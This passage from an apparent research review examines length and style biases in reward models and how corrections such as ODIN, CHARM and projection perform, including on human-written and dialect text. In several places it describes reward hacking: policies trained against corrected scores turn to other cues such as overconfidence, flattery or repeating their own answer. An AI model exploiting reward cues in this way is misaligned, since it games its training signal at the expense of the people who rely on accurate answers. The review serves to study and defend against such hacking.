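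The researchers trained on WebGPT with three base models and also tested the Vicuna 7B version on two other datasets. The table shows accuracy, with the rank correlation between score and length in brackets.

| Base model and test data | Uncorrected | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, WebGPT | 62.2% (0.51) | 57.9% (−0.07) | 63.2% (−0.02) |
| Vicuna 13B, WebGPT | 63.3% (0.27) | 58.7% (0.23) | 62.9% (0.22) |
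| Llama 3 8B, WebGPT | 64.5% (0.44) | 60.2% (−0.13) | 63.3% (0.26) |
| Vicuna 7B, part of HH-RLHF | 63.4% (0.66) | 63.1% (0.23) | 65.1% (0.32) |
| Vicuna 7B, technical questions | 60.7% (0.36) | 54.4% (0.10) | 59.1% (0.20) |

The adaptive method was more accurate than ODIN in all five cases, but it beat the uncorrected model in only two. With Vicuna 13B, ODIN lost almost five points of accuracy and barely reduced the correlation, so a loss of accuracy doesn't show that a correction has removed much bias.

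To check whether a(x) responds to the subject, the team used posts from four Reddit forums. They measured accuracy twice, once with the preferred answer lengthened and the other shortened, and once with the changes reversed. A large difference between the two means that the model relies heavily on length. Across the forums, the adaptive method's reliance on length followed the correlation between people's ratings and length more closely than ODIN's or the uncorrected model's did.

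However, the method learns a(x) from votes, so it will also reward length wherever voters are merely impressed by it. It pushes r_L towards a linear relation with length, so it can't easily represent a prompt for which 200 words is too short and 600 too long. FiMi-RM can learn a curve but can't vary it by prompt.

### Holding quality fixed

Whether a penalty removes real quality depends on the answers being compared. In the earlier 1,000 pairs, voters always chose the correct answer, which was the longer one 700 times. In a second hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, the correct answer is the longer one only 500 times. Voters choose the correct answer in all 500 of those pairs, but in 200 of the other 500 they choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one. The longer answer therefore wins 700 votes in both sets.

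The table shows the average scores that a perfect reward model would give to longer and shorter answers if it scored correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1.

| Answers compared | Voters ignore length: longer / shorter | Voters lean towards length: longer / shorter |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.4 / −0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Winners only | 1 / 1 | 0.43 / 1 |
| Losers only | −1 / −1 | −1 / −0.43 |
| Correct answers only | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
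| Wrong answers only | −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 |

ODIN, FiMi-RM and the unconditional MMD penalty compare all answers. They don't penalise a perfect reward model if voters are biased towards long answers, but they do if longer answers really are better. The conditional MMD penalty does the opposite, penalising a perfect model when voters are biased towards length. With that bias, a short answer has to be correct to win but a long one doesn't, so making short and long winners score alike would give long answers an undeserved bonus.

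DIR has the same weakness as the conditional penalty because it always subtracts the loser's activations from the winner's. In the second set, whenever the winner is worse than the loser, it is also longer, so even activations that encoded only quality would carry some information about length.

Comparing correct answers only with correct answers, and wrong ones only with wrong ones, treats the perfect model properly in both sets. The conditional penalty did this in the flattery test, because the winner was always the correct answer, and it worked best there. It also did this on the film reviews but lowered accuracy, so holding correctness fixed doesn't guarantee a good reward model.

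Developers can easily get correctness labels for maths and code. For open-ended prompts, they would need people to rate the content separately, as clinicians did in the study by Elhassan and colleagues. The correction could still remove credit for qualities that correlate with length but that the ratings leave out, such as clear explanation.

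## Does a correction hold for answers by people as well as by models?

Researchers have developed and tested most corrections on answers written by language models. The answers in RewardBench 2, for example, come almost entirely from 20 language models, and one of the training sets that Malik and colleagues used contains about 270,000 pairs of model-written answers. But reward models also score human writing, such as when developers use them to filter training data. People often write shorter answers than chatbots do, with less formatting and in a wider range of dialects, so a correction fitted on model answers could adjust the scores of human answers too much or too little.

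### Beyond the end of the length curve

Suppose a developer fits a length curve to model-written answers of 150 to 500 words. The typical score is 1.0 at 150 words and 1.6 at 300. A person answers a question correctly in 30 words and scores −0.3, while a model's padded 300-word answer to the same question scores 1.8. The model's answer is 0.2 above the typical score for its length. The developer can't make the same comparison for the person's answer because the curve was fitted without any answers that short.

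The developer could hold the curve at its 150-word value or extend it downwards as a straight line, which gives 0.52 at 30 words. But suppose 30-word answers actually average −0.6 because scores drop steeply among very short answers, as they do in the curves Zhao and colleagues fitted.

| Typical score subtracted from the human answer | Human answer | Model answer | Human answer's predicted chance of winning |
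|---|---|---|---|
| No correction to either answer | −0.3 | 1.8 | 11% |
| 1.0 (curve held flat) | −1.3 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.52 (curve extended) | −0.82 | 0.2 | 27% |
| −0.6 (true average at 30 words) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 52% |

Either guess leaves the short correct answer well behind. The correction can also give very short answers too many points, if the curve is steep at its lower end but those answers score better than the extended line predicts. Locally weighted regression doesn't reveal this, because it still finds a group of nearest answers even if they all have at least 150 words.

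A shared curve can also fail within its range. It subtracts the same amount from a 200-word human answer as from a 200-word model answer, so if the reward model gives higher scores to the way models write, the correction leaves that difference unchanged.

Directions in a network's activations may also depend on the answers used to find them. Fein and colleagues took their direction for verbosity from maths solutions, but for best-of-N on AlpacaEval they built a new one from answers to 293 general prompts, because the choice of data matters more for open-ended prompts. With the new direction, the average size of the within-prompt correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Language models wrote both sets of answers, and human writing may differ more from either set than the two sets differ from each other.

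### Scores that depend on which model wrote the answer

Even among model-written answers, reward models don't treat all sources alike. Fein and colleagues measured how much a score depends on an answer's resemblance to a particular language model's writing. For each answer they computed

resemblance to model m = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p,

where s_m is the log-probability that model m assigns to the answer, divided by the answer's size in bytes. Subtracting the median removes the part that reflects how predictable the text is for any model. The team did this for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 answers that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts.

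For each of the five reward models, the rank correlation between score and resemblance averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value across the ten language models. For individual language models, it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Squaring these figures suggests that resemblance is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in score ranks on average, and 4 to 16% in the strongest cases.

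Some of this sensitivity may be justified, since a model whose style goes with high scores may also write better answers. The correlations also pool all prompts, which can distort them. Fein and colleagues class the sensitivity among the biases too entangled with content to fix by removing a single direction. They had no human-written answers, so their result doesn't show whether human writing gains or loses.

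Malik and colleagues found a related bias, in which reward models favour answers from the model they were built from. They had eight language models answer 977 prompts, and ranked the eight answers to each prompt by each reward model's scores. Reward models built from Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of the Qwen and Tulu families. Because all the reward models scored the same answers, differences in quality between the eight models can't explain this. The bias was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated the reward models by training data. No reward model is built from a person, so human answers can't benefit from this bias.

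The implicit reward used in DPO provides more direct evidence on human text. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) describes using such a reward, built from publicly available models, to detect machine-written text. A higher reward indicates that the text is more likely to be machine-written. This kind of score can therefore carry information about whether a person or a model wrote the text, although it doesn't come from a separate network trained on votes.

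### Correcting for the source with Arena ratings

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for which model wrote the answer, not for a particular style feature. The researchers used five reward models to score many chatbots' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, then compared each chatbot's average score with its Arena rating. Scores generally rose with ratings, but some chatbots scored much higher than their ratings would suggest. These overrated chatbots had all had additional preference training, including Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model.

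The correction compares an overrated chatbot with a reference chatbot. Their Arena ratings, R_o and R_ref, imply that the overrated one should win with probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_ref − R_o)/400)).

The team looks for an offset Δ that brings the reward model's average prediction to this value:

average of σ(r_o + Δ − r_ref) = P.

Suppose the reward model gives the overrated chatbot an 80% chance of winning on every prompt, while the ratings imply 45%. The chatbot's lead is 1.39 points and should be −0.20, so Δ is −1.59. The team adds Δ to the chatbot's scores on 20,000 prompts, picks the winner of each pair again, and trains the reward model further on the new labels.

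The table shows results on RM-Bench. Mismatch is the gap between the reward model's win rate for the overrated chatbot and the rate implied by Arena, divided by the larger of P and 1 − P. The last column is derived from the team's figures.

| Reward model | Mismatch before | Average accuracy | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 2024 | 0.64 | 69.9 → 71.5 | 40.9 → 40.1 |
| FsfairX | 0.55 | 67.7 → 68.5 | 41.6 → 42.1 |
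| RM-Mistral | 0.53 | 64.7 → 65.2 | 50.8 → 53.2 |
| GRM | 0.51 | 67.9 → 69.0 | 32.6 → 36.6 |
| BTRM | 0.16 | 66.3 → 66.0 | 53.6 → 57.3 |

Accuracy rose for the four reward models with a large mismatch. Skywork's scores also moved closer to Arena's ratings for two chatbots that the team had not used in the correction. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method makes reward models more robust to style, partly because the average scores for RM-Bench's three styles moved closer together. But the gap between Easy and Hard barely changed for Skywork and widened for the other four, so most of these models relied on elaborate style at least as much as before.

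The new labels also overcorrected for some cues. Answers with emojis won 2.38 times as often as they lost in the original labels, but only 0.61 times as often after the offset. The same ratio fell from 1.24 to 0.87 for bold text and stayed at about 1.05 for length. The overcorrection probably happened because the overrated chatbot used more emojis and bold text than the reference, so lowering all its scores made answers with those cues lose more often. A reward model trained on the new labels could then penalise emojis in a human answer that was never overrated.

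The method can't be extended directly to human answers, because people have no Arena rating. Developers would first need votes comparing human and model answers. The right offset also varies by subject. When GPT-5 sorted the prompts into six categories, the mismatch ranged from 0.32 for maths and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Using a separate offset for each category raised Skywork's average accuracy by a further 0.9 points.

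### AI judges and human writing

More research on human text exists for AI judges, though their results don't carry over automatically to reward models.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine language models choose between human and machine-written summaries of news and how-to articles. To rule out an effect of length, they kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked for machine-written ones of about 100. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if it was the same both times. The nine models rarely chose the human summary. Nearly all of them preferred the machine-written one more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. This happened even when the summaries came from a model with one billion parameters. But no people judged the same pairs, so some of these choices may have been right.

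In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated stories on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing who had written them. The model systematically favoured the machine-written stories, and its scores differed substantially from the human ones.

Haverals (2025) found in *The human-authorship halo* that both people and AI judges favour literary text when they believe a person wrote it. Authorship labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' by 34.3. Anyone comparing human and model answers should therefore hide the source from the judges.

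A preference for model-written text is not always a mistake. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that people don't always prefer human-written text either, particularly when they can't tell where it came from. As with length, developers need votes or correctness labels to decide how much of that preference to remove.

### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) compares reward models' scores for African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English, the variety used in most preference data. The researchers translated the prompts and answers in the original RewardBench into AAL, using rules that AAL speakers had checked. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAL versions, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the mainstream version of a text higher on average.

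The researchers then scored AAL texts that people had written, mostly on social media, against mainstream versions that people had also written. Only six of the 17 models significantly preferred the mainstream version, while nine preferred the AAL one. SOLAR, for example, favoured mainstream English by 0.47 standard deviations on the translated texts but AAL by 0.65 on the human-written ones.

The translations and the human texts differ in more than their source. The human texts were not answers to anything, so the researchers gave the reward models an empty prompt. These texts also had no labels for which was better, so the four-point loss of accuracy was measured only on the translations. Still, a developer who measured dialect bias on translated text alone and added points for AAL would have increased nine models' existing preference for AAL, at least on human texts like these. The same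 could happen with a length correction based only on rewritten model answers.

### Reward models on stories by people

The best evidence on reward models and human text comes from story writing. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. Random guessing would pick the preferred story 25% of the time. The 2024 Skywork model built from Llama picked it 31% of the time, and the best existing reward model with a single numerical output picked it 50% of the time.

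For some prompts, the preferred story was written by a person and the rejected ones by language models. Existing reward models did significantly worse on these prompts than on those where language models had written every story. They tended to pick a machine-written story over the human one. The human stories may also have differed in length and layout, so the result doesn't separate the effect of authorship from that of style.

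Xia and colleagues trained their own reward models on about 100,000 pairs, many based on human stories, and these did better on the human-against-model comparisons. But the human story always wins in those comparisons, so a program that could only recognise human writing would get every one right. Simply pairing human stories with model-written ones had caused a similar problem in training, which converged quickly and gave poor results. The team attributes this to the large differences in quality and surface style. For some of the data, they therefore had two language models continue the same story, showed only one of them the human continuation, and labelled that model's version the winner.

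*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) shows how easily a text's source can be mistaken for its quality. Its test of writing quality mixes human and machine-written text. A commercial AI detector agreed with the quality judgements only where people had judged a machine-written text worse than a human one. On samples that didn't involve telling the two apart, it did little better than chance. An ordinary reward model that scored 93% on RewardBench did far worse on this test, though still better than chance.

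Some tests of creative writing use only text written by language models, such as the 1,800 pairs in *Beyond Correctness* (2025). The researchers screened out factual errors and large differences in length, and ordinary reward models then chose the preferred text only 52.7% of the time.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing a length correction on answers by both people and models. They took human stories from a Reddit forum and used upvotes to measure preference. The longer story was preferred in 65% of pairs, so they discarded pairs until the distribution of length differences was symmetrical. A reward model trained on a larger set without this step strongly preferred longer stories, and its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%. The best reward model trained on balanced data reached 78%, although it was also a larger network.

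Fein, Russo and colleagues then used that model to rank new stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 64 for each of 40 prompts. Online workers who compared the model's top and bottom choices preferred the top one 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. The model's scores were therefore somewhat useful on machine-written stories, though 57% is modest for the best of 64 against the worst. The team did not measure how strongly the scores depended on length or compare them with those of an unbalanced model.

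Bu and colleagues also tested their adaptive length correction on WebGPT's model-written answers and Reddit posts, but used different prompts for each. No published study appears to measure the effect of length or style in human and model answers to the same prompts, before and after a correction. It is unknown whether the corrections described so far work equally well on human writing.

### A test that crosses source with style

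To find out, developers could collect human and model answers to the same prompts and prepare a plain and an elaborate version of each, with the same content. People should restyle the human answers, because an answer that a language model has expanded is no longer fully human-written. A simple program can add or remove Markdown without changing any words. Checkers who don't know whether a person or a model wrote the answer should then confirm that both versions have the same content.

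For each source, the style effect is

E = average over prompts of r(x, elaborate version) − r(x, plain version),

and the difference between the sources is D = E_model − E_person. If the style is spurious on these prompts, both effects should be close to zero after a correction.

Suppose a developer estimates from model answers that an elaborate style adds 0.9 points to the score, and so subtracts 0.9 from the score of every elaborate answer. The table shows invented average scores for correct answers.

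| Source | Plain | Elaborate, before | Effect, before | Elaborate, after | Effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Model | 1.0 | 1.9 | +0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |

The correction removes the entire bonus for elaborate style from model answers, but in human answers it turns a small bonus into a penalty twice the size. D, the difference between the two sources, stays at 0.6 because the correction subtracts the same amount from both.

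Combining the sources can hide the problem. If the developer had fitted the correction to both sources together and subtracted 0.6, the effects would be −0.3 for people and +0.3 for models, which average to zero. Fitting a separate correction for each source would solve this, but the developer would need to know whether a person or a model wrote each answer. Methods that remove a different amount from each answer, such as projection, could reduce D without that knowledge, and so could training on ties from both sources.

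The separate 0.6-point gap between plain human and plain model answers may reflect quality, so the developer also needs pairs in which a correct human answer competes with a wrong model answer. The human reference solutions in RewardBench's maths problems could supply some of these. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0.8 points less than a correct one from the same source in the same style.

| Correct human answer | Wrong model answer | Human answer's lead, before | After |
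|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Plain | Elaborate | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Elaborate | Plain | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Elaborate | Elaborate | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The correction fixes one of the four comparisons and breaks another, so the correct human answer wins two of them both before and after. A correct model answer beats a wrong human one by at least 1.1 points in every case, so a test that used only those pairs would show perfect accuracy. The developer needs both kinds of pair, because a reward model that gave higher scores to one source regardless of correctness would do well on one kind.

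The human and model answers should also overlap in length. If the human answers have 20 to 150 words and the model answers 150 to 500, D could come entirely from a curve that is steeper for short answers, whoever wrote them. The developer can restrict the main comparison to lengths that both sources cover, and report shorter human answers separately. Matching closely on length can discard most of the data. When Fang and colleagues kept only articles with human summaries of 95 to 105 words, 562 of about 4,000 remained. Asking people and models to write to the same set lengths would discard less, but the human answers would be less typical of what people write.

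Finally, the developer needs to know how precise D is, which the bootstrap estimates by resampling the data. The four scores for a prompt are not independent, so the developer should resample whole prompts. With 200 prompts, this means drawing 200 with replacement, keeping all four scores for each, and recomputing D. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the D values gives the 95% confidence interval.

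If D averages 0.6 across 200 prompts and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.88. With 50 prompts it would run from about 0.05 to 1.15, and the test would usually miss a real difference of 0.3. The developer should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. Showing that D lies within 0.2 points of zero would take at least 400 prompts, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

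## What happens when a policy is trained against the corrected score?

All the tests described so far use answers written before training starts. Training then shifts the policy towards different answers that the corrected score ranks highly. A correction that works on the old answers can fail on these new ones, because removing the reward for one cue changes how much other cues matter.

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by taking its real quality and adding 1 point per 100 tokens, plus 0.5 points if it sounds certain. Before training, a policy gives two answers to a question equally often. The last two rows of the table show how often it would give each answer after training with β = 0.1.

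| | Cautious, correct answer | Confident, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 120 tokens | 90 tokens |
| Quality | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Points due to length | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Points due to confidence | 0 | 0.5 |
| Original score | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Score corrected for length | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Share after training on the original score | 88% | 12% |
| Share after training on the corrected score | 27% | 73% |

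The correction removes exactly the right amount for length, so on a fixed set of equally confident answers, the corrected score would rank every pair by quality. But here the length bonus had been offsetting part of the confidence bonus, and without it the wrong answer scores higher. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for when correcting for one cue makes the policy exploit another.

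### A training run with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues found this effect when they trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. They scored the answers with the Llama version of Skywork-V2 and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed.

| Average over four policies | No penalty | Largest penalty |
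|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policies also got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence, and their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem. Training without a penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused them to change.

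The length penalty may explain the rise in confidence, because hedging makes answers longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so it lowers the score by 0.72 points under the largest penalty. The reward model already gave direct wording higher scores, so dropping the hedge improved both parts of the corrected score. The large loss of accuracy is harder to explain, because shorter answers also leave less room to work through a question, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of confidence.

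The penalties were probably much larger than the reward model's bias. Fein and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between this model's scores and the lengths of answers to the same prompt on AlpacaEval. If the scores for a prompt had a standard deviation of 5 points and the lengths had a standard deviation of 100 tokens, scores would rise by an average of about 0.7 points per 100 tokens. The penalties of 4 and 8 points would then be about 6 and 12 times too large. The experiment is therefore better evidence about strong penalties than about corrections fitted to a measured bias.

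It also covers only one starting policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Running four seeds per setting makes a chance result less likely, but other models might still behave differently.

Correlations between cues suggest which cue a policy might exploit next, but they don't predict it reliably. Lamparth and colleagues also studied 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. This suggests that a length penalty might encourage flattery, but in the training run the penalty didn't significantly change how often the policies gave in to the user.

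### A correction that changed the direction of the drift

A correction can also leave scores dependent enough on length for a policy to exploit this in training. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies on maths problems using scores from a critic, a network that predicts whether a solution will be right. The critic learned from checked solutions instead of human votes, but it also had a length bias. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower (correlation −0.43).

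The team estimated the effect of length on the score separately for right and wrong solutions, so that the correction would not remove credit for being right. They then trained four policies with different strengths of correction. They measured strength as the spread of the adjustments among answers to the same problem, divided by the score gap between right and wrong answers. They measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

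| Strength of the correction | Change in answer length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without a correction, the policy shortened its answers. With the full correction, it lengthened them, and its accuracy rose the most before falling the furthest. The full correction added 0.129 points to the longest solutions and subtracted 0.108 from the shortest, a difference of 0.237, while the average gap between right and wrong solutions was 0.256. A policy that could write long solutions without the usual drop in the critic's score would therefore gain almost as much as from getting the problem right.

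The number of times a solution stated its own answer was a better sign of the damage than its length. This count rose from 1.8 to 67.9 during training, and its correlation with accuracy on new problems was −0.87, compared with −0.51 for length. A developer who tracked only length, confidence and flattery would have missed this increase.

The team prevented the drift by replacing the corrected score with a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Once a solution passes the threshold, a higher score earns no extra reward. Three policies trained this way remained stable for more than 300 steps. By step 300, however, the threshold had become too lenient, and the share of solutions it rewarded was about five percentage points above the share that were right. The method is also harder to apply to open-ended answers, which have no obvious dividing line between right and wrong.

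Controlling length doesn't always make a policy worse. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a method that rescales rewards within each group of answers to a prompt. On Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic test of chat quality, Qwen3 8B's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens with ordinary GRPO. With the new method it grew to only 1,178 tokens, while the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This is good evidence that better chat scores don't require longer answers, but answer length and test score don't show whether the policy became more confident or flattering.

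### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval test the answers that a policy writes after training, so they can detect changes that a test on a fixed set of answers misses. AlpacaEval's AI judge compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, and tends to prefer the longer answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

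They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, which in simplified notation is

P(policy's answer wins) = σ(a + φ · tanh(d/s) + b · γ).

Here a is the policy's general advantage over the reference model, d is the length difference, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is the weight on length. The last term accounts for prompt difficulty, γ, and b is how much the policy's relative performance depends on it. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

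Suppose a and b are zero and φ is 0.8. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other then has a 65% chance of winning. At two standard deviations the chance rises only to 68%, because tanh flattens out. Setting the length term to zero brings the chance down to 50% in both cases.

To test the method, the team asked several models to answer normally, as briefly as possible or in as much detail as possible.

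| Model | Measure | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled win rate | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Ordinary win rate | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Length-controlled win rate | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |

Across the models tested, the relative variation between the three instructions fell from 25% to 10%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the people voting there also tend to favour longer answers.

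The controlled rate still depends on length. Asking the older GPT-4 for detail instead of brevity raises it by 12 points. Some of that gain may be deserved, since detailed answers can contain information that concise ones leave out. Fein and colleagues point out that the method learns its adjustment across all prompts, so the adjustment may not be right for comparing answers to a single prompt. The method also doesn't control for other cues, so if the AI judge favours confident language, a policy could raise its rate by becoming overconfident.

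### Selecting the best of 64 answers

Fein and colleagues used this win rate to test two corrections, their own projection and Huang and colleagues' length curve, under best-of-N selection. Each reward model selected the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, with and without each correction.

The length curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between score and length but slightly strengthened the average correlation within prompts. Projection weakened the within-prompt correlation. The win rates in the table compare answers chosen with each correction against those chosen without it, so 50% means no change.

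| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | With length curve | With projection | Win rate, length curve | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
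| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| **Average** | | | | 49.7% | 51.1% |

Projection improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. For the Allen Institute's model, it reduced the within-prompt correlation almost to zero, but the chosen answers lost more often than they did with the length curve. A smaller correlation therefore didn't guarantee better answers, even when the team measured it on the same answers the reward model was choosing from.

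Results on maths problems don't depend on an AI judge. Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose among 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K problems that they had not used to fit the corrections. Average accuracy was 62.1% without a correction, 61.2% with the length curve and 62.8% with projection. Nearly all of projection's gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%.

The length curve hurt the Allen Institute's model most, reducing its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%, a loss of about 29 problems. The within-prompt correlation between length and score rose from 0.03 to 0.15, so the correction had created a preference for longer solutions. This could happen if harder problems led to longer solutions with lower scores. A curve fitted across problems would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would raise the scores of longer solutions to every problem.

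The study didn't measure whether the chosen answers also became more confident or flattering. Where quality fell, the cause could be an overcorrection for length or a shift to another cue.

### Why better fixed tests would not be enough

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the corrected score with one trained on the original score to distinguish the possible outcomes of a correction.

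| True quality | Other spurious cues unchanged | Other spurious cues changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with substitution |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They then prove that no test on fixed answers can always tell these outcomes apart, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses an example with three features, which we can think of as length (f₁), confidence (f₂) and quality (f₃):

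- true reward: f₃
- reward model's score: f₁ + f₂ + f₃
- corrected score: f₂ + f₃

In the fixed test set, the features are uncorrelated and have a variance of one. In the starting policy's answers, they also have an average of zero and a variance of one, but length can be correlated with confidence (covariance S₁₂) and with quality (covariance S₁₃). Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/β), up to a constant. If a single feature f follows a normal distribution and the score is f, the result is proportional to

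exp(−f²/2) · exp(f/β) ∝ exp(−(f − 1/β)²/2).

This is the same bell curve with its average moved from 0 to 1/β. When features are correlated, rewarding one moves the others as well. A reward for length therefore shifts average quality by S₁₃/β, and the direct reward for quality shifts it by 1/β. The averages after training are

- quality, original score: (1 + S₁₃)/β
- quality, corrected score: 1/β
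- confidence, original score: (1 + S₁₂)/β
- confidence, corrected score: 1/β

The correction thus changes quality by −S₁₃/β and confidence by −S₁₂/β. Four starting policies give four outcomes, shown here with β = 1.

| S₁₂ | S₁₃ | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Success with substitution |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
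| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

For the first two policies, longer answers tend to be worse, so the policy improves when the score no longer rewards length. For the other two, longer answers tend to be better, so the reward for length had been raising quality by accident. The fixed answers, their true quality and both sets of scores are identical in all four cases, so every accuracy figure or correlation calculated from them is identical too.

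The definition of substitution covers any change in another spurious cue, even one that many developers would welcome, such as the fall in confidence in the table. If S₁₂ were −0.5 instead, confidence would rise by 0.5, the same direction as in the training run, and the changes in quality would stay the same.

The proof shows only that fixed tests can miss these differences, and it applies only when the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy, a developer who knows β can weight each answer by exp(score/β) to estimate what training will do. This works poorly when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces. If one answer in 10,000 has a certain feature, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no answers with it, even if training would make the feature common.

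Results from real models also suggest that the starting policy matters. Lamparth and colleagues cite Malik and colleagues, who found that a reward model's high benchmark scores can fail to carry over to reinforcement learning when the policy comes from a different model family. They also cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

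### Testing the trained policies

A second result by Lamparth and colleagues shows what would be enough. If developers know the average change in true quality and in every other spurious cue between the two trained policies, they can identify the outcome. This also works for DPO, because the comparison needs only the policies' answers. In practice, the recommendations amount to the following:

1. Use the original and corrected scores for best-of-N or a short training run, starting from at least two policies from different model families.
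2. Measure the correctness of the resulting answers, as well as the usual benchmark scores.
3. Measure cues that the correction did not target. For a length correction, these should include at least confidence and flattery.
4. Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction.

A smaller spread in scores weakens training, as with the correction for hedging. In the proof's example, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the scores on the fixed answers from 1.73 to 1.41. Training on these narrower scores is equivalent to rescaling them to their original spread and raising β by 22%. Some of a policy's changes could therefore come from weaker training rather than from removing the length bonus.

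If quality falls without a change in other cues, developers can try applying only part of the correction. If quality improves at half strength, the full correction was too large. In the example's overcorrection case, subtracting a fraction c of the length term changes quality by −0.5c, so even a small correction makes answers worse, because the reward for length was helping that starting policy produce better ones.

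Measured changes are never exactly zero, so developers also need a margin of error. Lamparth and colleagues suggest basing it on the standard error of each change. Developers who check many cues without adjusting for the number of comparisons will sometimes mistake noise for substitution. The researchers accept this because they think missing a real substitution is worse.

None of the 30 published works in their survey met this standard. Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the best-of-64 test above. Twelve found that quality improved in the answers of a trained policy or in answers chosen by the reward model, but didn't report the necessary range of other cues. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in quality at that stage. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the resulting answers. Many of these corrections may still work well, since missing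 measurements don't show that a method failed.

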